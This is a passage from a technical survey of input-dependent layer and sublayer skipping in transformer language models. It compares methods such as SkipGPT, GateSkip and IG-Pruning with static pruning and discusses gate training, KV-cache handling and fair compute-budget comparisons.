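Zhao and colleagues lower the temperature steadily from 5 to 1. A high temperature keeps the gradient useful when the two totals are far apart. With a gap of 4.6 in favor of running, the soft value at τ = 1 is 0.99 and its slope is only 0.01, so the gate hardly learns. At τ = 5, the soft value is 0.72 and the slope is 0.04. A low temperature brings the soft value closer to the hard decision the model used.

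### The price of running a sublayer

SkipGPT's loss function is

L = L(language) + α·|T − r|

L(language) is the logarithm of perplexity, T is the target sparsity, and r is the share of sublayer runs that the gates skipped in this pass. α sets the penalty's strength, and Zhao and colleagues found that 8 works well. The model may miss the target if α is smaller, and the language loss gets worse if it is larger. At α = 8, missing the target by 5 percentage points adds 0.4 to the loss, the same amount that a 49% rise in perplexity would add.

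For a text of S tokens and a model with 64 sublayers, skipping one more sublayer for one token changes r by 1/(64·S) and the penalty by 8/(64·S). The language loss is an average over the S tokens, so this is equivalent to a change of 8/64 = 0.125 in the text's total loss, regardless of its length. When the model skips too little, running a sublayer for one token therefore lowers the training loss only if it multiplies the combined probability of the correct next tokens by more than about 1.13. When the model skips too much, each extra run lowers the penalty, so the skipped share stays near the target.

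### Gates first, then weights

The gates start out random, but the model is already pretrained, so Zhao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, they freeze the model and train only the gates for 10,000 steps of 16 texts each, which takes less than four hours on one graphics processor. In the optional second stage, they freeze the gates and repair the model with LoRA for another 10,000 steps. The gates now use no noise and choose the option with the higher score.

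Dropping the noise can change how much the model skips. A gate that gives every token a 75% probability of running skips a quarter of them with noise and none without it. The share skipped stays about the same only if the gates have learned to give clearly different scores to different tokens. SkipGPT's gates seem to have learned this, since its finished models skipped 25.4–25.5% of parameters against a target of 25%.

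To test whether the two stages matter, Zhao and colleagues also trained gates and LoRA weights together from the start. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks where guessing would give about 36%.

| Model and share of parameters skipped | Gates only | Gates, then LoRA | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 25% | 62.3% | 69.5% | 48.2% |
| LLaMA2-13B, 25% | 66.9% | 72.2% | 59.3% |
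| LLaMA3.1-8B, 25% | 69.3% | 72.3% | 44.5% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, 40% | 59.8% | 70.3% | 45.2% |

Training the gates and weights together worked worse than training the gates alone, even though it gave the optimizer more to adjust. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the weights adapt early to random routes, the gates can then no longer learn which sublayers the original model needed, and the weights adapt further to the bad routes.

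Perplexity would not have reliably revealed the problem. The jointly trained 13B model had a lower average perplexity than the one with trained gates only (18.2 against 24.2), even though its accuracy was almost eight points lower. The jointly trained 7B model had a perplexity of 10 on Wikipedia text, which would have raised little concern, but 346 on the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text and where the dense model scores 21.

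One control is to compare the trained gates with random ones. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) does this for gates inside attention, in a model of 31 million parameters trained from scratch. After 50,000 steps of joint training, the model with learned gates had a perplexity of 48.7, compared with 49.8 for a model whose gates stayed random and frozen. The dense model had 37.3, so learning the gates closed only about 9% of the gap between random gates and the dense model. When the model was already trained and frozen, the same type of gate came close to the best possible choices after 1,000 steps. If learned gates barely beat random ones, the weights have probably adapted to the gates instead of the other way round. Much longer joint training might still help, but the experiment did not test this.

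### GateSkip's smooth gates

Not everyone starts with random run-or-skip decisions. In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) present GateSkip, whose gates scale a sublayer's output by a number between 0 and 1:

h(l+1) = h(l) + σ(W·h(l) + b) ⊙ F(h(l))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrix W starts close to zero and every entry of b starts at 5. Since σ(5) = 0.993, the model at first behaves almost exactly like the dense one. The loss includes a penalty on the size of the gate values, weighted by 0.1, so training reduces how much of each update the model uses. All weights train together with the gates.

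GateSkip also uses the smooth values to rank tokens. For each sublayer, it averages each token's gate vector into one number and skips the tokens with the lowest averages. The share of tokens that can run falls from 100% to 80% during training, so the model learns to work with skipped updates. Once the model is trained, the engineer sets a fixed share for inference. For example, if five tokens have averages of 0.688, 0.690, 0.691, 0.702 and 0.703, and 60% can run, the threshold is 0.6906 and the first two tokens skip the sublayer.

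The scores in this example are realistic. In one attention sublayer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, tokens that should skip the sublayer scored between 0.68 and 0.695, and those that should run through it clustered around 0.702. Other layers show the same pattern, shifted by 0.002 to 0.005. A threshold of 0.70 would work in this sublayer but would make nearly every token skip in a layer where scores are 0.005 lower, so GateSkip ranks tokens within each layer.

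Laitenberger and colleagues varied the gate design on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and measured average accuracy on two benchmarks where the model writes out its reasoning. With 15% of the computation saved, the standard gate, which has one output per entry of the state, scored 23.2%. A gate with a single output scored 20.4%, but it adds only 0.004% to the model's parameters, while the standard gate adds about 4%. A gate with an extra layer scored 18.5%. The gate's position mattered most. With 5% of the computation saved, moving the gate from the sublayer's output to its input lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 5.5%.

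Freezing the model and training only GateSkip's gates, as Zhao and colleagues do with SkipGPT, lowered accuracy at 15% saved from 23.2% to 12.7%. Most of this loss did not come from skipping, so it does not necessarily contradict SkipGPT's result. Even with every token running, the frozen model scored 14.9% and the standard one 26.8%. Skipping 15% then lowered the frozen model's accuracy by 2.2 points and the standard one's by 3.6. The frozen model loses accuracy because GateSkip shrinks every update, including those it keeps, and the frozen weights can't compensate. SkipGPT's gates leave the updates they keep unchanged, so its model has less to compensate for.

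GateSkip avoids the trouble that SkipGPT's joint variant has, probably because its gates start open, so the weights never have to adapt to random routes. But no experiment has compared the two starting points on the same model.

### A quota for each layer or one target for the whole pass

GateSkip gives every layer the same quota of tokens. SkipGPT sets one target for the whole pass, so the gates can let one layer run for nearly all tokens and another for few. Some earlier methods give each token a quota instead. For example, suppose four tokens pass through two sublayers, and the budget allows four of the eight possible runs. The table lists how much each run would help.

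| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Sublayer 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two runs per sublayer, the best choice is to run the first sublayer on A and B and the second on A and any other token, for a total of 9 + 8 + 6 + 1 = 24. With one run per token, the best total is 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 = 26. With only the overall limit, the gates can choose the four most useful runs, for a total of 30.

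SkipGPT's target only holds on average, so the model might skip 15% of its runs on one text and 35% on another. A quota per layer instead fixes the amount of computation in advance.

During decoding, each text produces only one new token at a time, so GateSkip has to apply its quota by ranking tokens from different texts in the same batch against each other. Whether a token runs a layer can therefore depend on what other users have asked. If the batch contains only one text, the published algorithm, taken literally, would compare the newest token's score with itself and skip that token in every layer. A real system would need some other threshold then.

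### One decision per prompt

*Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, by researchers at Apple and UC Santa Barbara, selects which parts of the MLPs to use once per prompt and keeps that selection for the whole answer. An MLP computes σ(X·W₁)·W₂, where σ is a nonlinear function. Each column of W₁ and its matching row of W₂ form one unit. A separate 302-million-parameter language model reads the prompt and scores every unit in every layer. In the nine-billion-parameter version of the main model, each of the 56 layers keeps the 6,656 highest-scoring of its 24,576 units, which leaves about three billion parameters active.

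The selection has to be trainable too, so a function called SoftTopK turns each layer's scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to the number of units to keep, then sets all but the highest values to zero. The remaining units keep their fractional values during training, so the scores receive gradients.

Training has two stages, and both change the scoring model and the main model together. The first continues pretraining on ordinary text. Each text is split into chunks, and the model has to predict each chunk using the units selected from the previous one. This matches how the method is used later, when it reads a prompt and selects the units that will generate the answer. The second stage uses several million examples of instructions with good responses. In a test with a six-billion-parameter model, leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 61.3% to 50.9% and on MMLU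 from 59.3% to 55.2%.

The paper compares the result with a dense model of the same active size, a statically pruned model of that size, and the full model. The statically pruned model was also trained to imitate a 12-billion-parameter model (distillation).

| Score | Dense 3B | Pruned and distilled 3B | 3B selected from 9B | Dense 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (three benchmarks) | 34.3 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
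| MATH (competition problems) | 31.8 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K | 69.3 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| MMLU | 61.8 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Planning the use of tools | 25.2 | 17.5 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| Obeying instructions (IFEval, per prompt) | 77.8 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| WinoGrande | 69.8 | 69.1 | 67.0 | 74.3 |

The dense 3B model had an advantage, since it trained on nine trillion tokens of text and the others on five. The selected model still clearly beat it on coding, mathematics and tool use, and came close to the full 9B model on those tasks. The selected model lost to the pruned and distilled model on IFEval and to both small models on WinoGrande. It has the same active size as the small models but needs more storage, because the device has to keep all nine billion parameters and the scoring model. The instruction data is internal to the company, so others cannot repeat the experiment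 exactly.

Most of the benefit on these benchmarks comes from knowing the kind of task, and little from knowing the particular question. To test this, the researchers also wrote one short description for each task and used the same selection for every question in it. Coding accuracy was 40.6% with the shared selection and 42.0% with a new selection for each prompt. On MATH, accuracy was 36.8% with the shared selection and 36.7% with a new one for each prompt. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the shared selection was slightly better on both.

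*IG-Pruning* (Qiao, Zhang and Feng, 2025) takes this idea further and prepares only 16 masks in advance. A small encoder converts sample texts into vectors, which are grouped into 16 clusters of texts with similar meanings. The method then trains one mask per cluster over the attention and MLP sublayers, with the model frozen. During training, the mask values are random and continuous, but the method stretches them slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips them to that range, so many are exactly 0 or 1. For each new prompt, the model uses the mask of the nearest cluster. Training all 16 masks takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs at up to about 25% sparsity.

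With a quarter of the sublayers of Llama-3-8B skipped, the method averaged 59.4% over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The best static method reached 52.0% and the dense model 68.1%. Some of that lead came from better calibration data. When Qiao and colleagues trained their masks on the Wikipedia text that the static methods used, the average fell to 55.9%. SLEB, one of the static methods, didn't improve with the better data.

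The method also differs from the static methods in two ways at once. It picks a mask for each input, and it trains its masks with gradient descent instead of using scores or a search. Training a single mask the same way would separate the two effects, but the experiment never used fewer than four clusters. At 12.5% sparsity, the averages were 63.8% with four clusters, 61.1% with eight and 67.0% with 16. Qiao and colleagues describe this as steady improvement, but eight clusters did worse than four, and worse than the best static method (62.6%). The number of clusters seems to matter, but nobody has explained how yet.

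Training gates on labels also avoids the gradient problem. In *Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), a gate at each layer can skip the layer, run it once or run it twice. For each of 4,000 training questions, a search tried up to 50 routes and kept the shortest one that gave the right answer. The choices along that route became the gates' labels. The search took 961,000 runs of the model, all before deployment. The gates then learn to predict the labels by ordinary classification, while the model stays frozen. They got 96.8% of the labels right, compared with about 90% for always predicting "run once". The gates reduced computation only slightly, from 331 to 324 layer runs per question in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but accuracy rose from 46.1% to 48.9%.

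Heakl and colleagues also tested which inputs the gates need. On a set of mathematics problems, gates that used only the word vectors entering the first layer scored 30.0%, compared with 38.6% for gates that used the state just before their own layer and 35.2% for the dense model. This suggests that the type of question alone is a poor basis for routing. IG-Pruning routes on little more than question type and does well against static pruning, but its masks skip many more sublayers, and the dense model is harder to outperform than static pruning.

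### Gates that never close

The simplest way training can fail is that the model learns to skip nothing. If training only minimizes the language loss, running everything is nearly always the safest choice. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) reports that training then tends to activate more of the model, and *LayerRoute* (2026) notes that without a penalty, nothing pushes its gates to close. Accuracy still looks excellent, so the failure is hard to see without counting how often the model skips something.

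A penalty with a fixed strength may be too weak for one layer and too strong for another. The paper on middle layers gives each layer its own penalty, which starts at zero and changes after every training step in proportion to how far the layer's average gate value is from its target. The paper also sets a target for the variance of gate values across tokens, because the average doesn't show whether a gate treats tokens differently. If every token has a gate value of 0.75, the average is 0.75 and the variance is zero. If the gate is fully open for three quarters of the tokens and shut for the rest, the average is the same but the variance is 0.19. Engineers can also measure the variance in a finished model to find gates that give every token the same value, which act as permanent masks but add computation.

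Penalties that begin too early can also do damage by shutting off units before the network has learned to use them. In *Switchable Activation Networks*, Ale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the penalty off at first, then raise it gradually. They also penalize a network only when it runs more than its target, so it can skip more without penalty.

### Soft gates in training and hard gates in use

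Ale and colleagues also describe a failure that can make a model look far better than it is. Their image classifiers learn with soft gates, which multiply a unit's output by a value between 0 and 1. A gate value of 0.1 shrinks the unit's outputs to a tenth, but many image networks then apply batch normalization, which rescales each unit's outputs to a standard size and so undoes the shrinking. The network works as if the gate were fully open. When the model is used, a threshold of 0.5 turns this gate off completely, removing the unit's contribution. Accuracy with soft gates may be nearly perfect even though only a few percent of the gates are above the threshold.

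Measuring accuracy on the same data with soft gates and then with hard ones shows whether the switch to hard gates lowers it. Batch normalization adds a further problem because it uses averages recorded during training, which no longer fit once many units are off. Ale and colleagues recompute these averages by running data through the hard-gated network without changing its weights. Language models do not need this step because they normalize each token's state afresh.

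The straight-through estimator removes most of the mismatch, since the forward pass uses hard decisions during training too. SkipGPT still has a smaller mismatch, between noisy and noise-free decisions. GateSkip's mismatch lies in between. A token that runs gets about 70% of the update and a token that skips gets none, so a difference of 0.01 in gate value can decide which happens. Skipping during training is meant to prepare the model for this. The one-billion-parameter model's accuracy held at 23.6% with 20% of the computation saved, the most used in its training, and fell to 19.8% at 25%. The larger models showed no such drop.

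### Missing entries in the KV cache

A token that skips an MLP affects only its own state, but one that skips attention may also affect later tokens, because they read its keys and values from the KV cache. If a token skips attention in layer 20, the method has to specify what layer 20's cache holds for it.

Storing no keys or values for skipped tokens takes the least computation and also saves memory. In D-LLM, a method with gates for each token, later tokens can't attend to a token in the layers it skipped, according to Zhao and colleagues. *Probe and Skip* (2026) also computes and stores keys and values only for the tokens that run, while the model reads the prompt. But leaving out a token can change the result of attention. Suppose a later token would put weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three earlier tokens whose values are 10, 1 and 4, for a result of 7.6. If the first token is missing,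 the other two weights grow to 0.67 and 0.33, and the result is 2. When *Informed Routing in LLMs* (2025) hid skipped tokens from the tokens that ran, at 25% sparsity, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.9 to 11.2.

GateSkip fills the gap by copying the keys and values from the layer below. *SkipOPU* (2026), which describes a chip design for such models, mentions a similar approach that reuses the entries from the last layer the token ran. Copying takes almost no compute, but each layer computes keys and queries with its own weights, so attention compares a copied key with queries made by a different layer's weights. GateSkip trains the model's weights along with the gates, so the model can learn to compensate for this mismatch, which a frozen model can't do.

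The safest option is to compute the keys and values anyway and skip only the rest of attention. *vSkipper* (2026), a system for serving models with gates to many users, requires every layer to write its own keys and values for every token, because standard techniques for handling many requests at once rely on a complete cache. This reduces the savings from skipping. IG-Pruning also computes the keys and values, and in Llama-3-8B its masks mostly remove attention, the sublayer that uses less arithmetic. Skipping 25% of the sublayers therefore reduced the arithmetic by only 10%.

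IG-Pruning may not need to compute and store keys and values for skipped attention layers within a single answer. Its mask stays the same for the whole text, so if a layer's attention is off, the model never reads that layer's cache. The stored entries become useful only if the mask changes, for example when a follow-up question in the same conversation falls into a different cluster. The layer's attention would then run for new tokens and need the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Instruction-Following Pruning doesn't have this problem because it removes only parts of the MLPs, which store nothing in the cache.

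## How to compare the two at the same computation budget

IG-Pruning skips 25% of the sublayers and saves 10% of the arithmetic. Either figure could set the budget in a comparison with a statically pruned model, and the choice can determine which method looks better.

### Four ways to run 24 of 32 layers

Static pruning at 25% sparsity deletes eight layers from a 32-layer model, so the model runs 24 layers for every input. A gated version could run 16 layers on half of its inputs and all 32 on the other half. It would also average 24 layers, but in the worst case it would do as much computation as the dense model. The table adds two other gated versions with different gating rules.

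| | Layers run per input | Average | Maximum | Layers in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static pruning | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gates with an average of 24 | 16 or 32 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Gates with a limit of 24 | 16 or 24 | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| Gates that always run 24 | 24, chosen for each input | 24 | 24 | 32 |

A company that pays for electricity over millions of requests cares about the average computation per request, while a service that promises every answer within a second cares about the maximum. A phone may not have enough memory for 32 layers.

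Gates that always run 24 layers, like those of Zhou and colleagues, can outperform static pruning only by choosing better layers for each input. Gates that only have to meet the budget on average can also give hard inputs more layers than easy ones.

### Parameters, arithmetic and time

In Zhao and colleagues' tables, SkipGPT skips over 40% of a model's parameters per token on average. They describe these parameters as removed, but the next token may need them, so all eight billion parameters of LLaMA-3.1-8B stay in memory, along with the gates. A static method that removes 40% of the parameters can delete them permanently.

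The share of computation that gates skip also depends on whether we count parameters, sublayer runs or arithmetic. SkipGPT's gates skip attention more often than MLPs, so suppose they skip 45% of attention runs and 15% of MLP runs, which is 30% of all sublayer runs. An MLP has about twice as many parameters as an attention sublayer, so the share of parameters skipped is (0.45 + 2·0.15)/3 = 25%. On long texts, attention takes more arithmetic than the MLP because each token attends to all the earlier ones. If attention takes three units of arithmetic and the MLP two, the gates save (3·0.45 + 2·0.15)/5 = 33% of the arithmetic. Deleting eight whole layers out of 32 saves 25% by all three counts. Zhao and colleagues match methods by parameters, so SkipGPT does less arithmetic on long texts than the static methods it is compared with.

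Less arithmetic doesn't guarantee a matching gain in speed. Hu and colleagues found that per-input depth pruning at 50% sparsity sped up decoding only as much as static depth pruning at 23%.

A time budget also has to specify which work it includes. *A Rigor-Matched Audit of Periodic-Step Layer Skipping for Efficient LLM Inference* (Sikdar, 2026) compares the speed of two methods that search for good settings while generating answers. ConfLayers stops at an early layer when that layer's provisional answer is confident enough. SWIFT drafts several tokens with some layers skipped, and then the full model checks them. When the timing included the search, SWIFT was slower than ConfLayers in two of four test settings. Without the search, SWIFT was faster in all four. Including the search makes sense for a short session, but the search matters less over a long one, because both methods keep the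 settings they find.

### When the actual budget differs from the planned one

A threshold that saves the intended amount of computation on one set of texts may save quite a different amount on another. Steimle, Elsken and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Skip the Baseline*, measured this in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks the best-matching few experts for each token, often eight of 128. MoDES, a method for models that read both text and images, skips some of the chosen experts.

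Steimle and colleagues set MoDES to run 1.2 experts per token on a calibration set of questions about images. It ran 0.58 on average on six other image benchmarks, and 7.96 on GSM8K, which has no images. MoDES skips experts mostly on image tokens, so the planned saving of 85% almost disappeared on GSM8K. A comparison based on the planned budget would have understated the computation MoDES used to reach its good GSM8K accuracy by a factor of about seven.

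Researchers therefore need to measure a gated model's computation on the same inputs as its accuracy.

### What to keep equal

Both methods should start from the same dense model, so that final accuracy and accuracy loss rank them the same way. *Fire Together Wire Together* (Elkerdawy, Elhoushi and colleagues, 2021) compares gates with static pruning on ResNet34, an image classifier. FPGM, a static method, went from 73.9% accuracy to 72.5% with 41% less arithmetic, and the paper's gated network went from 73.3% to 72.2% with 47% less. FPGM therefore has the higher final accuracy, but the gated network lost less accuracy relative to its dense model.

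Both methods should also get equal repair training, with the same data, number of steps and LoRA matrix size. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B, LoRA raised the accuracy of a model pruned with ShortGPT from 40.0% to 62.4%, a gain larger than most differences between pruning methods.

The comparison needs several budgets because rankings change as more computation is removed. In the repaired models of Hinostroza and colleagues, random choices performed comparably to the other selection methods at 25% pruning but not at 50%. Measured budgets rarely match, so Laitenberger and colleagues interpolate linearly between their measured points to estimate accuracy at 5%, 10% and so on. This works if the points are close together, but wider gaps can hide a sudden collapse in accuracy.

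Several random seeds are necessary too. Sikdar tested an unpruned Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 100 GSM8K questions per run, and it scored 26%, 14% and 14% with three different seeds. At the average accuracy of 18%, the standard error with 100 questions is √(0.18·0.82/100), or 3.8 points. Two methods tested on separate sets of 100 questions would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

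Repeated runs can also overturn a finding. Sikdar, who wrote *LayerRoute*, first reported that its gates skipped different amounts on tool-use requests and planning tasks, but withdrew the claim when the difference did not reappear with several seeds.

Finally, the comparison requires checking that the gated model actually skips computation. Training computes updates even where gates are closed, so evaluation code copied from training can run the full model while the logs show savings. Sikdar checked that the gated model's output differed from its output with all gates open, that the baseline ran every layer, and that the number of layer calls fell when gates closed.

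### Four controls

Even under equal conditions, a gated model can score well for reasons unrelated to good routing. Four controls test for these reasons.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random skipping at the same rate | The model tolerates missing layers, whichever they are |
| Best fixed subset of layers | The gates have only learned which layers matter least on average |
| Smaller dense model | A model that was small from the start does as well for the same work |
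| Dense model with the same fine-tuning | The fine-tuning produced the gain, and the gates did not |

The fixed subset is the most informative control, because it isolates the effect of adapting to the input. Zhou and colleagues found that layer rankings vary, which is a reason to expect gates to outperform a fixed subset but doesn't show that they do. *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that using a language model's hidden states to choose layers for tokens is not consistently better than using fixed learned vectors. Gates can also settle into a nearly fixed pattern. In MobileNet, a small image classifier, Elkerdawy and colleagues found that the gates in early layers selected few different groups of filters, and these layers behaved much like statically pruned ones.

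Testing every subset to find the best one is impossible, since there are about 490 trillion ways to remove 16 of 64 sublayers. A practical substitute is to train a fixed mask the same way as the gates. For SkipGPT, this would mean replacing each gate's matrix with two learned scores, one for skipping the sublayer and one for running it, that do not depend on the token. The noise, temperature, sparsity penalty, data and 10,000 training steps would stay the same. If the real gates beat this mask by several points, the gain comes from adapting to the token.

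A gate can respond to its input without improving the model. *LayerRoute* includes a direct check that the input-dependent part of each gate substantially changes which computation runs. Sikdar then compared LayerRoute with LayerDrop, which removes the same layers for every input, after training both with the same LoRA budget. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches a reference.

| Qwen model and task | LayerRoute (gates) | LayerDrop (fixed) |
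|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, GSM8K | 13.7%, 1.08 times as fast | 1.0%, 1.30 times as fast |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.3%, 1.32 times as fast | 6.0%, 1.25 times as fast |
| 0.5B, news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.102, 1.33 times as fast | 0.091, 1.29 times as fast |
| 1.5B, news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.150, 1.09 times as fast | 0.134, 1.25 times as fast |

LayerRoute scored higher than LayerDrop in three of the four settings, but it also saved more time in only one of them, summaries with the smaller model. In the other two it saved much less. On GSM8K with the larger model, LayerRoute answered one question in 300 correctly, while ordinary decoding with the unmodified model got 41%. The comparison is inconclusive, partly because the speeds don't match. LayerDrop also doesn't give the best fixed subset of layers, since it trains with random layers missing and picks its subset from the statistics of that training.

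A comparison with a smaller dense model shows whether pruning is needed at all. ResNet18 does about half as much arithmetic as ResNet34 and scores 69.8% on ImageNet. Elkerdawy and colleagues' gated ResNet34 scored 71.7% with 52% less arithmetic than the dense version, so it was more accurate than ResNet18 for about the same arithmetic. Steimle and colleagues found the opposite for deep cuts to Gemma4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google. When it ran 2.5 or fewer of its usual eight experts per token, every skipping method did worse on average than Gemma4-E4B, a dense model that has 85% fewer parameters and takes far less memory.

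The ideal comparison for a gated model includes two dense models, one with as many parameters as the gated model uses per token and one with as many as it stores. The second is usually the original model, which should receive the same fine-tuning as the gated model.

### SkipGPT against static pruning

Zhao and colleagues compared SkipGPT with seven static methods on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, where random guessing would score about 36%. "Best static" is whichever static method scored highest in that column.

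| | 25% skipped | 25%, repaired | 40% skipped | 40%, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipGPT | 69.3% | 72.3% | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| Best static | 53.6% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 54.4% |
| Dense model | 72.7% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 72.8% |

(In the repaired columns, the dense model received the same LoRA training as the others.)

At the 25% level, SkipGPT without repair beat every static method with repair. Repair reduced SkipGPT's lead from 16 points to 10 at that level, but the lead stayed at 16 points at the 40% level.

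SkipGPT's lead was smaller on older models. With 25% skipped and repair applied, it scored 69.5% on LLaMA2-7B, against 64.9% for the best static method. On LLaMA2-13B the scores were 72.2% and 69.0%. Static pruning appears to hurt LLaMA-3.1-8B more than either older model, so results from that model alone would overstate SkipGPT's typical advantage.

The perplexity results are less clear. At 25% without repair, Shortened LLaMA averaged 19.4 over two text collections and SkipGPT averaged 21.7. Shortened LLaMA picks its layers by their effect on perplexity, so it should do well on this measure, but its accuracy was only 49.7%, against 69.3% for SkipGPT. After repair, SkipGPT also had lower perplexity, at 9.4 against 10.7, while the dense model had 8.4.

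Gated methods do not always perform well. Zhao and colleagues also ran two other gated methods at 25%, and their own gates trained jointly with the weights. These three scored between 41.9% and 45.0% on LLaMA-3.1-8B, below all seven repaired static methods. The difference between good and bad gates was about 27 points, far more than the difference between SkipGPT and static pruning.

The comparison with a dense model fine-tuned with LoRA matters most for the claim that SkipGPT can surpass the original model. On LLaMA2-7B, SkipGPT scored 69.5% and the original 68.7%, but the original scored 70.0% after the same LoRA training. Nearly all of the difference comes from BoolQ, where the score depends heavily on a model's default answer. SkipGPT scored 77.6% on it, the original 71.6%, and the fine-tuned original 79.0%. On the other six benchmarks, SkipGPT and the original both averaged 68.2%. Compared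 with the fine-tuned dense model, SkipGPT scores about half a point lower with 25% skipped, on both LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. With 40% skipped, it scores 2.5 points lower. These losses are small for the amount of computation skipped.

### Would a trained fixed mask do as well?

The comparison gives SkipGPT's gates a large data advantage, because they trained on up to 160,000 sample texts while the static methods scored layers on 100. Repair training was the same for both. The experiment therefore changes both whether the choice of what to skip depends on the token and how much data is used to make that choice. A fixed mask trained like the gates would separate the two effects, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such a mask.

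Other results suggest roughly how much the extra training could explain. After repair at 25%, the four static methods that delete whole layers scored between 59.3% and 62.4% on LLaMA-3.1-8B, although they choose layers in very different ways. The results of Hinostroza and colleagues fit this pattern. Once the model has been repaired, a better fixed choice of layers at 25% seems to add a few points at most, so it probably would not close a gap of ten. At 40% the choice matters more, and a trained mask might recover a larger part of the 16 points.

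The results from Zhao and colleagues also warrant caution because the paper reports only one run per setting. All seven accuracy benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they could miss the kind of damage to written answers that Sok and colleagues found.

Zhao and colleagues test a wider range of budgets in an appendix. On LLaMA2-13B, SkipGPT without repair had a lower perplexity at 70% sparsity than JointLayerDrop at 50%. Their table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 4.9 to 6.8 with 25% of the parameters skipped, although they conclude that it begins to rise noticeably only at 80%. The results support the ranking of the two methods better than they support the claim that most of the model is redundant.

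### GateSkip and its two baselines

GateSkip's main test includes random skipping, with five seeds per setting. The table gives the one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the two benchmarks with written reasoning.

| Computation saved | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without gates | 31.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Llama, random skipping | – | 10.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
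| GateSkip | 23.5% | 23.1% | 22.6% | 22.1% | 17.7% |

Accuracy collapses almost at once with random skipping but falls slowly with GateSkip. Training may explain part of the difference. GateSkip's weights were trained to work with skipped updates, but the random control apparently uses the ordinary Llama model, which was not. A better control would skip random tokens in the trained GateSkip model, or train the weights with random skipping from the start. Training with random gates was hard to beat in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*.

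Laitenberger and colleagues write that GateSkip saves up to 15% of the computation while keeping more than 90% of the baseline accuracy. Their baseline is GateSkip with nothing skipped, and GateSkip keeps 94% of that accuracy (22.1/23.5). It keeps 71% of the accuracy of the Llama model without gates (22.1/31.0). Adding the gates lowers accuracy by 7.4 points before any token skips anything, and skipping 15% lowers it by another 1.4. The 71% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to add gates to a working model.

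The first baseline can also give misleading results. On a version of MMLU in which the model writes its answers, GateSkip scored 14.0% with nothing skipped and 18.6% with 15% of computation saved. The second score is 133% of the baseline but still below the ungated model's 22.8%.

A three-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to follow instructions scored 49.0% on the reasoning questions when GateSkip saved 20% of the computation, compared with 36.5% for the original model. The 12.5-point gain may come entirely from GateSkip's training, which also teaches the model to reason through these kinds of question and to answer in the expected format. The table lists no dense model with the same training, so the effect of the gates can't be separated from the effect of the training.

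The five seeds also show how far one can trust GateSkip's other experiments. With nothing skipped, the standard one-billion-parameter model averaged 23.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. In the tests that compare gate designs, the same configuration scored 26.8%. A difference of two or three points between designs, like the one between single-output and standard gates, could therefore be noise. The collapse after moving the gate to the sublayer's input is too large to be noise.

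The GateSkip experiments include only a brief comparison with static pruning. The one-billion-parameter model scored 25.1% on the multiple-choice benchmarks after ShortGPT deleted a quarter of its layers, apparently with no further training. GateSkip scored 32.7% while saving 30% of the computation. As with SkipGPT, the gap might narrow if both methods received equal training.

### Gates that receive the budget as an input

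Most gates learn to meet one computation target and need retraining to meet another. *End-to-End Dynamic Sparsity for Resource-Adaptive LLM Inference* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, Meta and the University of North Carolina, 2026) introduces L2A (Learning to Allocate), which gives the gates a second input, a number b between 0 and 1 that sets how much computation the model may use. Some gates skip layers, others switch off heads, and one can end the model's written reasoning early. During training, b changes at random from one text to the next, so a single model learns to work at many budgets.

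In use, the system sets b from current conditions. If the deadline allows 60% of the time the dense model would need, and the free memory corresponds to a budget of 0.8, the system sets b to 0.6, the smaller of the two.

The training loss is

L(b) = L(language) + γ·L(distillation) + λ·(C(b) − B(b)) + λ_T·R

C(b) is the expected computation with the gates applied, B(b) is the target for budget b, and R is a penalty on long reasoning. The distillation term penalizes differences between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the dense model.

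If λ is a single constant, this formula doesn't train the gates to run more layers when b is high. The target B(b) doesn't depend on the gates, so its gradient is zero, and the penalty pushes computation down equally hard at every budget. SkipGPT's penalty, |T − r|, avoids this because its gradient changes sign when the model passes the target. Chen and colleagues suggest treating λ as a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts until the model meets its constraint. For this to work, λ would have to differ between budgets. Their plots show the gates following a changing budget, so the training presumably includes some such adjustment.

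Chen and colleagues compare L2A with two different baselines and call both "oracle" static pruning, a name that suggests the best possible fixed choice. One is ordinary static pruning, which removes layers and heads after profiling the model on calibration data. The other is the best fixed configuration that a search could find. The table shows results on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B.

| | Layers skipped | Heads skipped | GSM8K | Total time |
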